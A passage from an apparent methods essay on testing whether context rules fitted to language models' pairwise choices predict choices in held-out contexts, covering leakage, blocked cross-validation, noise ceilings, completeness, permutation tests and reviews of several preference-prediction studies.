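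The two columns have a correlation of 0.98, which is significant even with five contexts, but most of the agreement comes from vlog. Without it, the correlation is 0.77, and with only four contexts it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Trhlik and colleagues write that the new wording preserves the order of the contexts, but the neutral and news contexts change places. The effect of vlog scripts also appeared at every temperature and without reasoning. The data therefore support a distinctive effect of vlog scripts more strongly than a detailed profile across contexts.

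The gap also combines 15 countries and four traits into one number. A better analysis would compare each country's profile on each trait under the two wordings, which would show whether the same countries rise and fall in the same contexts. Trhlik and colleagues have published their models' answers, so other researchers may be able to do this without querying the models again.

A profile could replicate perfectly without following a rule, because idiosyncratic effects replicate too. Testing for a rule requires contexts outside the profile. For example, if speaking in the first person moves Llama 3.3 70B towards the Global South, a private diary should have a similar effect, but a documentary script with an impersonal narrator should not.

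## Predicting choices in contexts left out of the fit

A researcher can test a context rule on held-out contexts in five steps.

1. She names the context features that she expects to matter, such as whether the work involves software.
2. She writes the contexts, with several wordings each, and asks people who haven't seen the model's choices to decide which features each context has. She then sets some contexts aside.
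3. She collects choices in the remaining contexts, with both orders of the options equally common, and fits a context rule to them.
4. She freezes the rule, so that no feature or coefficient can change once she has seen the held-out choices.
5. She uses the rule to predict the choice probabilities in the held-out contexts and scores the predictions against the model's answers.

The average squared error is a convenient score. If the rule gives the bug a probability of 0.75 and the model picks the bug, the error is $(1 - 0.75)^2$, or about 0.06. If the model picks the poem, the error is $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 every time. Counting how often the rule predicts the more popular option is cruder, because it treats predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 as the same.

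### Two forms of context rule

One form of rule starts with a utility model and adjusts each option's score to the context:

$$u(x,c) = u_0(x) + \sum_k b_k\, f_k(c)\, g_k(x)$$

Here $u_0(x)$ is the score of option x before any adjustment, $f_k(c)$ is a feature of the context, and $g_k(x)$ is a feature of the option. The coefficient $b_k$ is the change in score when both features are present.

The earlier software rule for the bug and the poem needs only one term. Let $f$ be 1 for contexts that involve software and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 for technical tasks and 0 otherwise. If $b$ is 1.3, the probability of choosing the bug is the same as before, 0.75 in software contexts and 0.45 elsewhere.

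The option feature is necessary because only differences between scores affect choices, so a context that raised every score by 1.3 would not change any choice. The feature also lets the rule apply to options outside the fit. If the rule is right, a software context should add 1.3 to the score of any other technical task, such as configuring a printer.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, model people's choices with the same algebra as the rule above, but their "context" is the set of options on offer rather than the situation around the choice. The importance of each feature depends on the average features of those options. In a set of hotel bookings, for example, people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. When all the context coefficients are zero, their model reduces to a standard one with fixed preferences,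 just as the rule above becomes a context-free utility model when every $b_k$ is zero.

The other form keeps several rankings fixed and lets the context change how often the model uses each one:

$$P(x \succ y \mid c) = \sum_m \pi_m(c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_m(x)-u_m(y))}}$$

This resembles the mixture Chawla and colleagues fitted, except that the weights $\pi_m$ depend on the context. Suppose the model chooses the bug over the poem 90% of the time under one ranking and 30% of the time under another. If it uses the first ranking in 75% of calls in software contexts and 25% of calls elsewhere, the probability that it chooses the bug is again 0.75 in software contexts and 0.45 elsewhere.

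We need data beyond these figures to distinguish the two forms. Under the second form, the bug's probability would stay between 0.30 and 0.90 in every context, while the first form has no such limits. Within any single context, the first form is also a Bradley-Terry model, so unlike a mixture, it can't violate strong stochastic transitivity.

The table compares both forms with two alternatives, for 50 options, eight contexts and one context feature. The last column shows the predicted probability of choosing the bug in a new software context, such as repairing a database.

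| Model | Free parameters | Prediction in the new context |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free utility model | 49 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted scores | 50 | 0.75 |
| Two rankings with changing weights | 100 | 0.75 |
| Separate scores for each context | 392 | None |

Separate scores for each context, like those Trhlik and colleagues fitted, can describe the contexts used in the fit very closely, but they include no scores for a new one. The researcher could use the average of the other contexts' scores, but then her prediction would come from a context-free model.

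### What to hold out

"Held-out accuracy" can refer to tests of very different difficulty. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Held out | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | More calls of the same prompts | The estimates are precise |
| Wordings | A new description of the programming session | The effect doesn't depend on one phrase |
| Pairs | The bug against a recipe, after each has met other options | One set of scores covers many choices |
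| Options | Configuring a printer | The option features matter |
| Contexts of a known kind | Repairing a database, after other software tasks | The rule extends to similar situations |
| Whole kinds of context | Role-playing games, after only office work | The rule extends to unfamiliar situations |

Separate scores for each context can pass the first three tests because every option has a score in every context. Passing those tests is therefore no evidence of a context rule. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted scores predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and at least 89% in each of the 28 fits. But the held-out choices were between new pairs in the same setting, so they did not test prediction in new contexts.

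Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used several of the harder levels. They had three open-weight models play three games in which the player's own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with an environmental goal. Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied in stakes, length and partner. They held out whole scenarios, including every repeat and every decision. For a harder test, they used the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another.

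Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences from outside the games, some of which had the same payoffs as one another. Holding out one whole test could still leave the same choice in the training data as part of another test, so they ran a second version of the holdout that removed any training choice whose payoffs matched those in the held-out test.

### Leakage between similar contexts

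Contexts can overlap in the same way. Suppose a model happens to choose the bug 45% of the time when writing birthday cards, and does the same with anniversary cards because the prompts are nearly identical. If the researcher assigns contexts to the training and test sets at random, she may fit the rule on one kind of card and test it on the other. A very flexible rule could then score well by memorising how the model behaves when writing greeting cards. This is *leakage*, in which information about the test cases enters the fit through similar training cases.

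Ecologists have the same problem with animals and places. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that uses satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta to predict which habitats elk use. Ordinary *cross-validation*, the random division into groups that Chawla and colleagues used for pairs, put some of every elk's positions in every group, and the predictions looked outstanding. When all of an elk's positions were kept in the same group, the predictions were notably worse on average and much more variable.

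The second method is *blocked cross-validation*, which keeps related observations together. In a preference test, the greeting cards would form one block, which the researcher would hold out all at once. Blocking also affects which rule she chooses. In Roberts and colleagues' simulation of related species, random splits identified the right number of terms in at most 18% of runs and more often favoured an overly complex model.

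The right block size isn't always obvious. When Roberts and colleagues also kept elk with overlapping ranges in the same group, the predictions got no worse, which suggests that separating individual animals was enough. A researcher could similarly hold out greeting cards, then all short personal messages, then all personal writing, and see where the score stops falling.

Holding out a larger block can remove all the information about a feature. If she holds out every software context at once, the remaining contexts contain no information about $b$, and the rule can't predict anything about software. Roberts and colleagues warn that blocks can force a model to extrapolate in this way, and recommend spreading the values of each feature across the blocks. She could write software and non-software contexts for offices, schools and hobbies, and hold out all the school contexts. She could still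 estimate the effect of software from the office and hobby contexts.

### The number of contexts

Eight contexts with 1,225 pairs of options and 20 calls per pair produce 196,000 choices, but the sample size for testing a context rule is still eight. As with wordings, making more calls doesn't make up for having few contexts.

Suppose each context shifts the bug's log-odds by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across contexts. With four software contexts and four others, the standard error of the software effect $b$ is at least 0.35, however many calls she makes. With 16 of each, it could be as low as 0.18.

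Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, derive a guarantee that depends on the same number. They study predictions that carry over from one "domain" to another, such as from one group of experimental subjects to a new group. Suppose there are $n$ domains. The researcher fits her model on $r$ of them, records its error in each of the others, and repeats this for every possible choice of $r$. The probability that the error in a new domain will be no larger than the largest one she recorded is then at least

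$$\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

With rules fitted on four contexts at a time, this guarantees a probability of only 44% for eight contexts, but 88% for 40. The true probability may be higher, but she can't rely on that without further assumptions.

The guarantee also assumes that the new context comes from the same source as the old ones. If a researcher wrote all her contexts about office work, the guarantee doesn't cover role-playing games. Andrews and colleagues point out that the definition of a domain determines what a result is about. Their data came from 44 groups of subjects, but 30 of those groups came from a single paper, so they repeated the analysis with each paper as one domain and found similar results. A researcher with 40 contexts in five blocks should check whether her conclusion still holds when she treats each block as one context.

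Repeats are still useful for measuring sampling noise, but not every context needs them. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times and the other 400 once. To calculate the uncertainty of their scores, they resampled whole scenarios instead of single decisions, which avoids counting every decision as independent evidence.

### The noise ceiling and completeness

Even a perfect rule can't predict every answer. If the model picks the bug with probability $p$ and the rule predicts $q$, the expected squared error is

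$$p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

When the prediction is exactly right, the second term is zero and only the first remains. If $p$ is 0.75, the average error can't fall below about 0.19. The average of $p(1-p)$ over all the held-out choices is the *irreducible error*, which sets the noise ceiling.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this limit to put prediction errors on a common scale. A theory's *completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive prediction that the theory delivers:

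$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{rule error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{irreducible error}}$$

If the naive error is 0.24, the rule's error is 0.19 and the irreducible error is 0.14, the completeness is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. Two of Fudenberg and colleagues' results show why raw errors can mislead. In one task, theories had to predict the cash values people put on gambles. In the other, people made up sequences of eight coin flips, and theories had to predict the last flip.

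| Task | Naive error | Best theory | Estimated irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.2500 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The error for gambles can hardly be reduced without more information, for instance about the individual people, even though it looks large. The best theory of the coin flips barely improves on guessing, mostly because people who imitate a coin are hard to predict.

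For a context rule, the naive prediction should come from a context-free utility model fitted to the same training contexts, because a coin toss is too easy to beat. Suppose a coin toss has an error of 0.25, the context-free model has an error of 0.12, and the irreducible error is 0.10. Measured against the coin toss, the context-free model is already 87% complete, although it contains nothing about context.

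### Estimating the ceiling from repeated calls

The true choice probabilities are unknown, but repeated calls give an estimate of $p(1-p)$. Two independent calls with the same prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the irreducible error is half the rate of disagreement. If the model picks the bug in seven of ten calls, 21 of the 45 pairs of calls disagree, and the estimated error is half of 21/45, or about 0.23.

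Two other methods are more obvious, but they are biased in opposite directions. She could put the observed share into the formula, which gives $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. With ten calls, this estimate is a tenth too low on average. Fudenberg and colleagues use a *lookup table*, which predicts each new answer from the average of earlier answers to the same question. With nine earlier answers, its error is a ninth too high on average, because the averages are noisy. In the example with 50% completeness, the first method would typically give about 44% and the second about 59%.

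A lookup table's bias shrinks as answers accumulate. Fudenberg and colleagues had about 170 sequences for each possible result of the first seven coin flips. When they used only a tenth of their data, the table's error was 0.2592, which is worse than guessing.

The bias in scores based on accuracy is harder to correct. If the model is indifferent between two options, nobody can expect to predict more than half of its choices correctly. But in ten calls, the option chosen more often gets 62% of the choices on average, so a researcher who used that share as the maximum achievable accuracy would overestimate it by 12 percentage points on average.

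The *Bayes error* is the lowest achievable error rate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it directly from the probabilities of the labels, without training a classifier. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case in which the estimated minimum was higher than an actual classifier's error. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compared one emotion classifier with several estimates of the ceiling, the highest achievable performance. The share of the ceiling that the classifier reached ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimate. A share above 1 indicates a faulty estimate, so researchers should report how they estimated the ceiling.

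She also has to decide whether the ceiling should include wording effects. A rule based only on context features can't predict how choices will differ between two descriptions of the same context. In the earlier paraphrase example, the variance was 0.198 from sampling and 0.020 from wording. No rule could have an error below 0.198, and a rule that ignores wording couldn't go below about 0.218. Comparing that rule's error with 0.198 would penalise it for differences it was never meant to predict.

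### Shuffling the feature descriptions

A flexible rule may do well for reasons unrelated to its features. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their theory of gambles matches people's behaviour or could imitate almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes measuring *restrictiveness* as well as completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that this involves fitting a model to artificial data and checking how closely it can approximate them. If a model can fit nearly any data, its fit to the real choices is only weak evidence in its favour.

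A *permutation test* applies a similar idea to the features. The researcher keeps each context's choices but shuffles the feature descriptions between contexts, so the programming session might now count as "not software" and the birthday cards as "software". She fits the rule again, predicts the held-out contexts, and records the error. She repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with an error no larger than that of the real arrangement.

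The shuffle removes only the connection between features and choices. Each context keeps its own choice probabilities, so the context effects are exactly the same as in the real data. If she shuffled the choices instead, she would remove the context effects too, and a significant result could then mean only that contexts differ, which she already knew.

The number of contexts limits this test as well. With four software contexts and four others, the real arrangement always ties with the one in which every label is swapped, so the p-value can't fall below the 1 in 35 calculated earlier, or about 0.03. With five contexts, as in Trhlik and colleagues, a yes-or-no feature has at most ten arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however many choices the researcher collects.

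The test assumes that, if the features don't matter, any description could equally well have belonged to any context. Andrews and colleagues' guarantee similarly depends on the domains being interchangeable. Near-duplicates such as birthday and anniversary cards violate it, so she should group similar contexts into blocks and move each block's descriptions together.

### A rule that succeeds and a rule that fails

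The test can now be applied to the two invented models from the earlier table with eight contexts. For the first model, the researcher named software in advance as the relevant feature. For the second, she uses the rule she found only by looking at the figures, which predicts 0.44 in contexts that involve ceremonies or checking work and 0.70 elsewhere.

She keeps both rules fixed and tests them in four new contexts, with enough calls to the model to make sampling error negligible. The table shows the probability of choosing the bug.

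| New context | First model: predicted | First model: observed | Second model: predicted | Second model: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a database | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Checking a website for broken links | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Writing a retirement toast | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Writing a detective story | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The context-free predictions are the averages from the original eight contexts, 0.60 for the first model and 0.57 for the second.

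| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free error | 0.2400 | 0.2388 |
| Rule error | 0.2145 | 0.2739 |
| Irreducible error | 0.2140 | 0.2297 |
| Completeness in the eight old contexts | 99% | 93% |
| Completeness in the four new contexts | 98% | −384% |

Both rules fit very well in the contexts used to estimate them. In the new contexts, the software rule predicts almost perfectly, while the other rule predicts worse than a coin toss. The other rule's completeness is so extreme partly because the second model's choices vary little across the four new contexts, which leaves little for any rule to explain and makes the denominator of completeness small. The prediction errors are therefore easier to interpret than completeness here.

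A permutation test on the original eight contexts would not have exposed the bad rule, because both features separate the high figures from the low ones perfectly and would have received the minimum p-value of 0.03. That p-value is valid only if the feature was chosen before anyone saw the choices. With all 12 contexts, six of which involve software, there are 924 ways to assign the software label. Only the real assignment and the one with the labels swapped predict the four new contexts as well as the software rule does, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

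Four new contexts are very few, and the only two software tasks among them resemble earlier ones. The result supports the rule for contexts like those in the original set, but the researcher would need different tests to learn whether software matters in a role-playing game.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

A rule may fail to predict choices in held-out contexts because no rule exists, because the researcher specified the wrong features, or because she used too few contexts. Before comparing these explanations, she should check that the held-out choices varied enough between contexts for a rule to help. If predictions that ignore context already have close to the irreducible error, even the right rule could hardly improve on them.

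A correct rule can fail if it is fitted on too few contexts. Suppose software adds 0.5 to the bug's log-odds, and the idiosyncratic effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 as before. With four contexts of each type, there is about a 16% chance that the estimate of $b$ will be so far off that assuming no effect would predict better. With 16 of each type, the chance is about 0.5%. She can check for this by fitting the rule on 8, 16 and then 32 contexts and testing each fit on the same held-out contexts. If the error is still falling, she needs more contexts. If it has levelled off well above the ceiling, more contexts of the same sort probably won't help this rule.

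In that case she may have the wrong features. She can check this by giving a flexible machine-learning algorithm the full descriptions of the training contexts and having it predict choices in the held-out ones. If it clearly beats her rule, the descriptions contain predictive information that she missed. If it does no better, that is weaker evidence that she missed nothing, because the algorithm may also need more contexts than she has.

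A rule can also have the right features but the wrong coefficients. Andrews and colleagues measure *transfer deterioration*, a model's error in a new domain divided by its error after refitting there. Suppose the software rule predicts badly in role-playing games, but the same formula works well there with a $b$ of 0.3 instead of 1.3. Software then matters in both places, though much less in the games. If refitting hardly helps and the error remains large, the formula itself is inadequate. Andrews and colleagues warn that such a model still has low transfer deterioration, so the ratio means little without the error.

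A researcher can reasonably call the effects idiosyncratic if the context profile replicates across wordings, she has tried dozens of varied contexts, and neither her rule nor a flexible algorithm can predict choices in new ones. Someone might still think of a feature that explains the effects. If she thinks of one herself after looking at the failed predictions, she has to write new contexts to test it, because the held-out ones helped suggest it.

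## What prediction studies have shown, and what success leaves open

Several research groups have tested whether preferences fitted to some of a language model's choices predict its other choices. The tests differ greatly in what they hold out.

| Study | What the researchers held out | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Pairs of outcomes | The outcomes and the question |
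| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 5% of the pairs in each domain | The outcomes and the question |
| Khan and colleagues | Some of six cultural dimensions | The models, the countries and the survey |
| Abels and colleagues, within a game | Whole scenarios | The type of game and the instructions about what to value |
| Abels and colleagues, between games | A whole game | The instructions about what to value |

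None of these is a full test of a context rule, but the test between games comes closest.

### New pairs of familiar outcomes

In the test on new pairs by Mazeika and colleagues, each outcome already had a score from its other comparisons. They also tried to predict an option's score from the scores of other options. If receiving nothing has a score of 0 and receiving $100 has a score of 2 (invented figures), then a 50% chance of $100 should have a score of about 1. The average error fell as models became more capable. It also fell when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance when the score of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was predicted from the scores of victories by particular candidates. This test is harder than the one on new pairs, but the question and the setting still didn't change.

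Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. The larger Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data, and the researchers trained the 8B model to match the votes. On 2,550 test questions, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers consider this significant generalization, but the training and test questions came from the same 373 outcomes. If the split was random, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions, so the test again concerned new pairs of familiar outcomes.

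*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Seven models chose between outcomes in four domains. In three domains, each outcome was saving a certain number of people of one religion, people of one nationality, or animals of one species. The fourth contained 136 policy proposals. The researchers held out between 459 and 701 pairs in each domain, and accuracy on these pairs averaged 94% across the four domains.

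Some of those choices were easy to predict because most of the outcomes contained a number. For the same religion, nationality or species, the fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved. In the religion domain, every model's three highest outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest saved one person. The average accuracy there was 98.6%, but a rule that ignored religion and compared the two numbers would probably also do very well. For the policies, which had no such numbers, accuracy dropped to 92.1%. This is still high, so the scores must also capture something about the policies' content.

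### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

The competition that tested these scores as incentives had four tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. A sponsor would fund the promised outcome if the model's entry won.

In each of 8,400 comparisons, the model wrote one entry when promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another when promised one from the bottom third. The prompts were otherwise identical. Three other language models judged which entry was better, with each pair presented in both orders and the promised outcomes hidden.

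The table gives the win rate for the first-named entry in each comparison, excluding ties, and includes several control experiments. A win rate of 50% would mean that the promised outcome made no difference.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome against help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
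| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-ranked outcomes had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort had a clear effect in 25. The models could therefore write better entries than they usually did, and the judges could recognise the improvement. The plea also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, compared with less than two words for a high-ranked outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't produce an incentive effect either.

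To check whether the outcomes were too similar in value to matter, the researchers tested whether the win rate rose with the gap between the two utilities, and found no reliable trend. Each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds that the high-ranked entry would win by an estimated 1.03 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.14). At the upper end of that interval, a gap of 4 units, close to the largest in the data, would raise the win rate from 50% to about 63%. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence against a powerful incentive than against a weak one.

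The harmful outcomes, however, show that a promised outcome can affect quality. The researchers chose them because training had probably taught the models to oppose them, and did not take them from each model's ranking. By the models' own preferences, they may be far worse than anything in the bottom third. A researcher could test this by including the harmful outcomes in the pairwise choices and checking whether their fitted utilities predict how much the writing deteriorates.

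The null result also doesn't show that the preferences have no influence outside the original test. A conscientious translator may have firm views about charities and still translate equally well for all of them. Models may similarly have learned to do a task well whenever someone asks, and the plea for effort may have worked because it was itself a request. According to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a separate study by Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A context rule fitted to choices might therefore predict other choices well but not effort.

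### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues used three games in which a model and a scripted partner each received ten tokens per round. In the *public goods game*, the players could contribute tokens to a common project. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, they risked losing some of their remaining tokens if they contributed too little. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, they drew on a shared stock that could run out. Many scenarios also had environmental consequences. The prompt included the rule the partner followed, so the model didn't have to guess how the partner would play.

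To describe preferences in all three games, the researchers used a single utility function:

$$U = \frac{1}{10}\Big\{m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - q\,|X-Y| + hE\Big\}$$

Here $X$ is the model's earnings, $Y$ is the partner's earnings and $E$ is the environmental outcome. The parameters $m$, $q$ and $h$ are the weights on money, inequality and the environment in the model's choices, and $a$ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings. Other parameters allow for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move.

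The researchers fitted these parameters separately for each of three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B), each game and each set of instructions. In 23 cases the instructions called for a particular balance of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. A control condition had no such instructions.

Within a game, the fitted model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than a version that assumed the instructed priorities, even when that version could adjust its parameters for mistakes and planning. The language models therefore departed from their instructions in ways that recurred in new scenarios. Abels and colleagues kept scenarios that differed only in their environmental stakes in the same split, which reduced the risk of leakage between near-duplicates.

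To test transfer between games, they recalculated the value of each action under the new game's rules and compared the transferred parameters' predictions with those of an ideal player who knew the instructed priorities and almost never made a mistake. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as this ideal player. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best.

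The ideal player is a fairly weak baseline. It gives almost no probability to any action other than the best one, so a single unexpected choice can ruin its likelihood score, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge. A better comparison would refit the parameters in the new game and measure how much less accurate the transferred parameters are.

The instructions also make transfer easier. A model told to care only about the environment receives the same instruction in every game, so good predictions may show only that it follows the instruction similarly across games. Even with the same instruction, the estimated environmental weight, averaged over the three models, was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The control condition would test more directly whether a model's uninstructed preferences carry over, but the reported transfer scores cover only the 23 sets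 of instructions.

This test also differs from the test of a context rule because the game's rules change what each action leads to while the preferences stay fixed. Success therefore supports context-free preferences combined with different beliefs about consequences. A context rule would require the weights to depend on features of the game, such as whether contributions prevent a loss or produce a gain. Three games are far too few to fit and test such a rule.

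### Generous in a questionnaire and selfish in a game

Abels and colleagues also fitted the same utility function to the 15 tests from outside the games. Most were established tests from economics and psychology, in which someone divides money with another person or gives up money for an environmental cause. In the control condition, the fitted weight on the other person's money in these tests was about equal to the weight on the model's own money, for all three models. In the games, the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero.

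For example, suppose a public goods game has one round and no environmental consequences, and the model's partner always contributes five tokens. Each token a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. If the model contributes nothing, it ends with 14 tokens and the partner with 8. If it contributes all ten of its tokens, it ends with 10 and the partner with 16.

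With $m = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, roughly as in the questionnaires if one ignores the environment, contributing everything has a utility of 1.3 and contributing nothing 1.1. With $a = 0$, roughly as in the games, the utilities are 1.0 and 1.4, so the two sets of estimates imply opposite choices.

Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire estimates to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the estimates predicted.

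The gap could reflect a conditional preference, with the model being generous in a questionnaire and self-interested in a game. But the two settings also differ in wording, the description of the other person and how the model answers. Each game had only one description and each set of priorities had only one wording, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from phrasing.

### From some cultural values to others

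Khan and colleagues asked whether a model's position on a few cultural issues predicts its position on others. They used a 24-question survey that measures six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty. They divided 65 countries at random among five models and had each model answer as someone from each of its 13 countries.

They then sorted the countries into clusters, first with all six dimensions and then with every smaller set of dimensions. To compare two sets of clusters, they used the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when the clusters are identical and about 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The index was close to 0 with very few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with more. Real survey answers from the same countries showed a similar pattern.

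The rise isn't good evidence that some dimensions predict others, because the full set of six always includes the smaller set. Suppose the six dimensions are completely unrelated and vary equally between countries. The squared distance between two countries is then the sum of six independent terms, and the distance based on $k$ dimensions contains $k$ of the same terms. The correlation between the two distances is

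$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{6}}$$

This is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five. With five dimensions, the distances would agree closely even though no dimension contained information about the missing one. The clusters would also tend to agree more as $k$ increased.

The poor agreement with few dimensions is more informative because it occurs despite the overlap. It supports Khan and colleagues' warning against describing a model's whole cultural outlook from one or two dimensions. Their results also depended on which dimensions they included. For the language models, including tolerance of uncertainty improved agreement most, and including long-term orientation reduced it most.

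The countries were divided among the models, so if one model tends to give extreme answers, its 13 countries may end up in the same cluster whatever their cultures. The same tendency could affect several dimensions, making them look more closely related than they are. Having every model answer for every country would remove this problem.

A cleaner test would use data from some countries to estimate how three dimensions predict a fourth, then use that relationship to predict the fourth dimension in other countries. The score would count only the predictions of the fourth dimension.

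### Simple theories and flexible algorithms

Andrews and colleagues compared how well economic theories and machine-learning algorithms predict the cash values that people place on gambles. The theories were standard theories of risk with only a few parameters, while the algorithms assumed much less about how people choose. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same group of people, but the theories held up more reliably in new groups.

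A context rule for a language model may have the same advantage. Suppose a researcher fits the software rule and a flexible algorithm to a model's choices in offices and schools. The algorithm might predict better in new office and school contexts because it has learned many small regularities, such as how the model responds to requests from teachers. Those regularities may be useless or misleading in a role-playing game, while the effect of software may remain. If she tests the two only in offices and schools, she could discard the rule that would have predicted better elsewhere.

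However, a simple rule transfers well only if it captures something the new contexts share with the old ones. The economic theories drew on decades of research into how people choose between gambles, while a rule newly invented for a language model has no such research behind it.

### What a successful rule might be following

Suppose the software rule for the bug and the poem keeps predicting correctly in dozens of new contexts. The model then has a conditional preference, but it might depend on any of several things that usually accompany software instead of on software itself.

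The model may favour whichever task suits the work it is doing. It may be guessing which task the user expects it to choose. It may be imitating people who typically write in that context, since programmers presumably fix more bugs than greeting-card writers do. Or it may respond to words such as "server" and "code", regardless of the work it is doing. All four explanations predict about 0.75 in ordinary software contexts and 0.45 elsewhere, so testing more contexts of the same kind won't distinguish them.

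The researcher needs contexts that separate these things. For each explanation, the table gives the probability of choosing the bug in four such contexts if that explanation alone is correct.

| New context | Suits the work | User's expectation | Typical author | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programming session in which the user has mentioned that she expects the model to pick the poem | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
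| A programming session after ten hours of debugging, when most programmers would rather write a poem | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Birthday cards for a software company, full of jokes about code and servers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Repairing an online shop after ten hours of work, described without technical words, for a user who expects the poem | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each of the first three contexts singles out one rival explanation. In the last context, only a preference for the task that suits the work predicts 0.75.

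More than one explanation may be partly right. The original gap between 0.75 and 0.45 is 1.3 in log-odds. If removing differences in the user's expectations reduces the gap to 0.9, guesses about the user account for about 30% of it, and something else has to explain the rest. Even if the preference for suitable work survives every test, it could be either a conditional desire or a fixed desire combined with beliefs that differ between contexts, as with the commuter's umbrella.

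### Testing for guesses about the user

The first context in the table is an imperfect test because a helpful model may treat "I expect you to pick the poem" as a polite request and comply, even if guesses about the user played no part in its earlier choices. A better test could remove the reason to guess by stating in the prompt, in both the programming session and the card session, that the user has no stake in the choice and will never learn the result. The gap between the two sessions should then shrink if the model is only trying to meet expectations, but remain if it favours the task that suits the work.

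The researcher could also ask the model, in separate calls, which task each user would expect. She could then test whether these answers or her software feature better predict the model's choices in contexts where the two predict different choices. The answers might be wrong about real users, but the explanation depends only on what the model would guess they expect.

Such guesses could also explain part of the gap Abels and colleagues found. A question about dividing money with a stranger resembles a test of generosity, while a game with tokens and rounds may suggest that the aim is to win. One could check this by telling the model in both settings that the researchers have no expectation about its choice, or by stating the same aim in both. If generosity in the questionnaires then fell towards its level in the games, the gap would look more like a result of how the model interpreted the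 purpose of each task.

### Testing for imitation

Language models can produce a coherent set of preferences that belongs to someone else. Mazeika and colleagues simulated politicians with only one sentence of instruction, and the model trained on their simulated assembly learned to reproduce the votes of invented citizens. So showing that a model's choices are coherent and predictable doesn't show whose preferences they express. The role experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also fits the explanation that the preferences belong to someone else, because calling the model a "world-class" writer improved its work, while outcomes the model itself had ranked highly did not.

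To test for imitation, the researcher could give real programmers and card writers the same choices in the same contexts. The most useful contexts are ones where people depart from the software rule, such as the end of a long day of debugging. Imitation becomes more likely if the model departs from the rule in the same places, and accurate imitation becomes less likely if the model keeps choosing the bug when tired programmers don't.

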